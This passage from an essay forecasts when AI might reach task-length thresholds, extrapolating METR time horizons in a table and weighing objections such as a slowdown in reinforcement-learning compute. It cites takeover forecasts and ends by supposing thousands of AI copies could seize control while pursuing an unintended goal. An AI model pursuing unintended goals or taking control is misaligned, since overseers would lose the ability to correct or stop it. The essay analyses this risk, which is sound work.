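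None of the milestones in the table is a succession. Lifland worries that people might lose control within 3 to 12 months, and thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In the discussion of Lifland's statement, an OpenAI employee remarked that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. This ambiguity makes takeover forecasts hard to compare unless forecasters say which they mean.

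### Which objections still apply

These trends improve on Kinnon's mainly because they measure what machines can do. Extrapolating the time horizon does not require assuming that a certain number of nodes produces a mind, or that more hardware will bring better software. The objection that organisation matters more than size therefore does not apply. The horizon also has no obvious ceiling, whereas the world's population limits the number of Internet users.

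The formula for dating a threshold works for task lengths too. Starting from a 40-hour week in September 2026, it gives:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's work (167 hours) | 2.1 | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
| One year's work (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11 | end of 2029 | early 2033 |

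These dates are near even at the slower rate. But the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so growth could still level off. The faster trend has lasted less than three years, and the last row's date at that rate would be reached only if the trend continued for longer than it has lasted so far. The 50% standard is also low, since few employers would keep an engineer who failed at half of their projects.

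*METR time horizons* gives a specific reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers have recently been devoting a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. While that share is small, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total. But a share that starts at 5% can double only 4.3 times before it reaches 100%, and after that reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power. The November figures showed no slowdown yet.

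The forecasts assume that models that succeed on tasks a computer can check will also succeed at work that requires judgement, so the critics' objections to METR's tasks apply fully to them. This assumption is a much smaller leap than Kinnon's from users to neurons, and researchers can test it by giving models real work.

Knowing when AI will reach any of these thresholds would not be enough to date a succession. An AI that could do a year's work at a time might still do only what people asked of it. An AI limited to shorter tasks might take control if thousands of copies pursued a goal that nobody had intended to give them.
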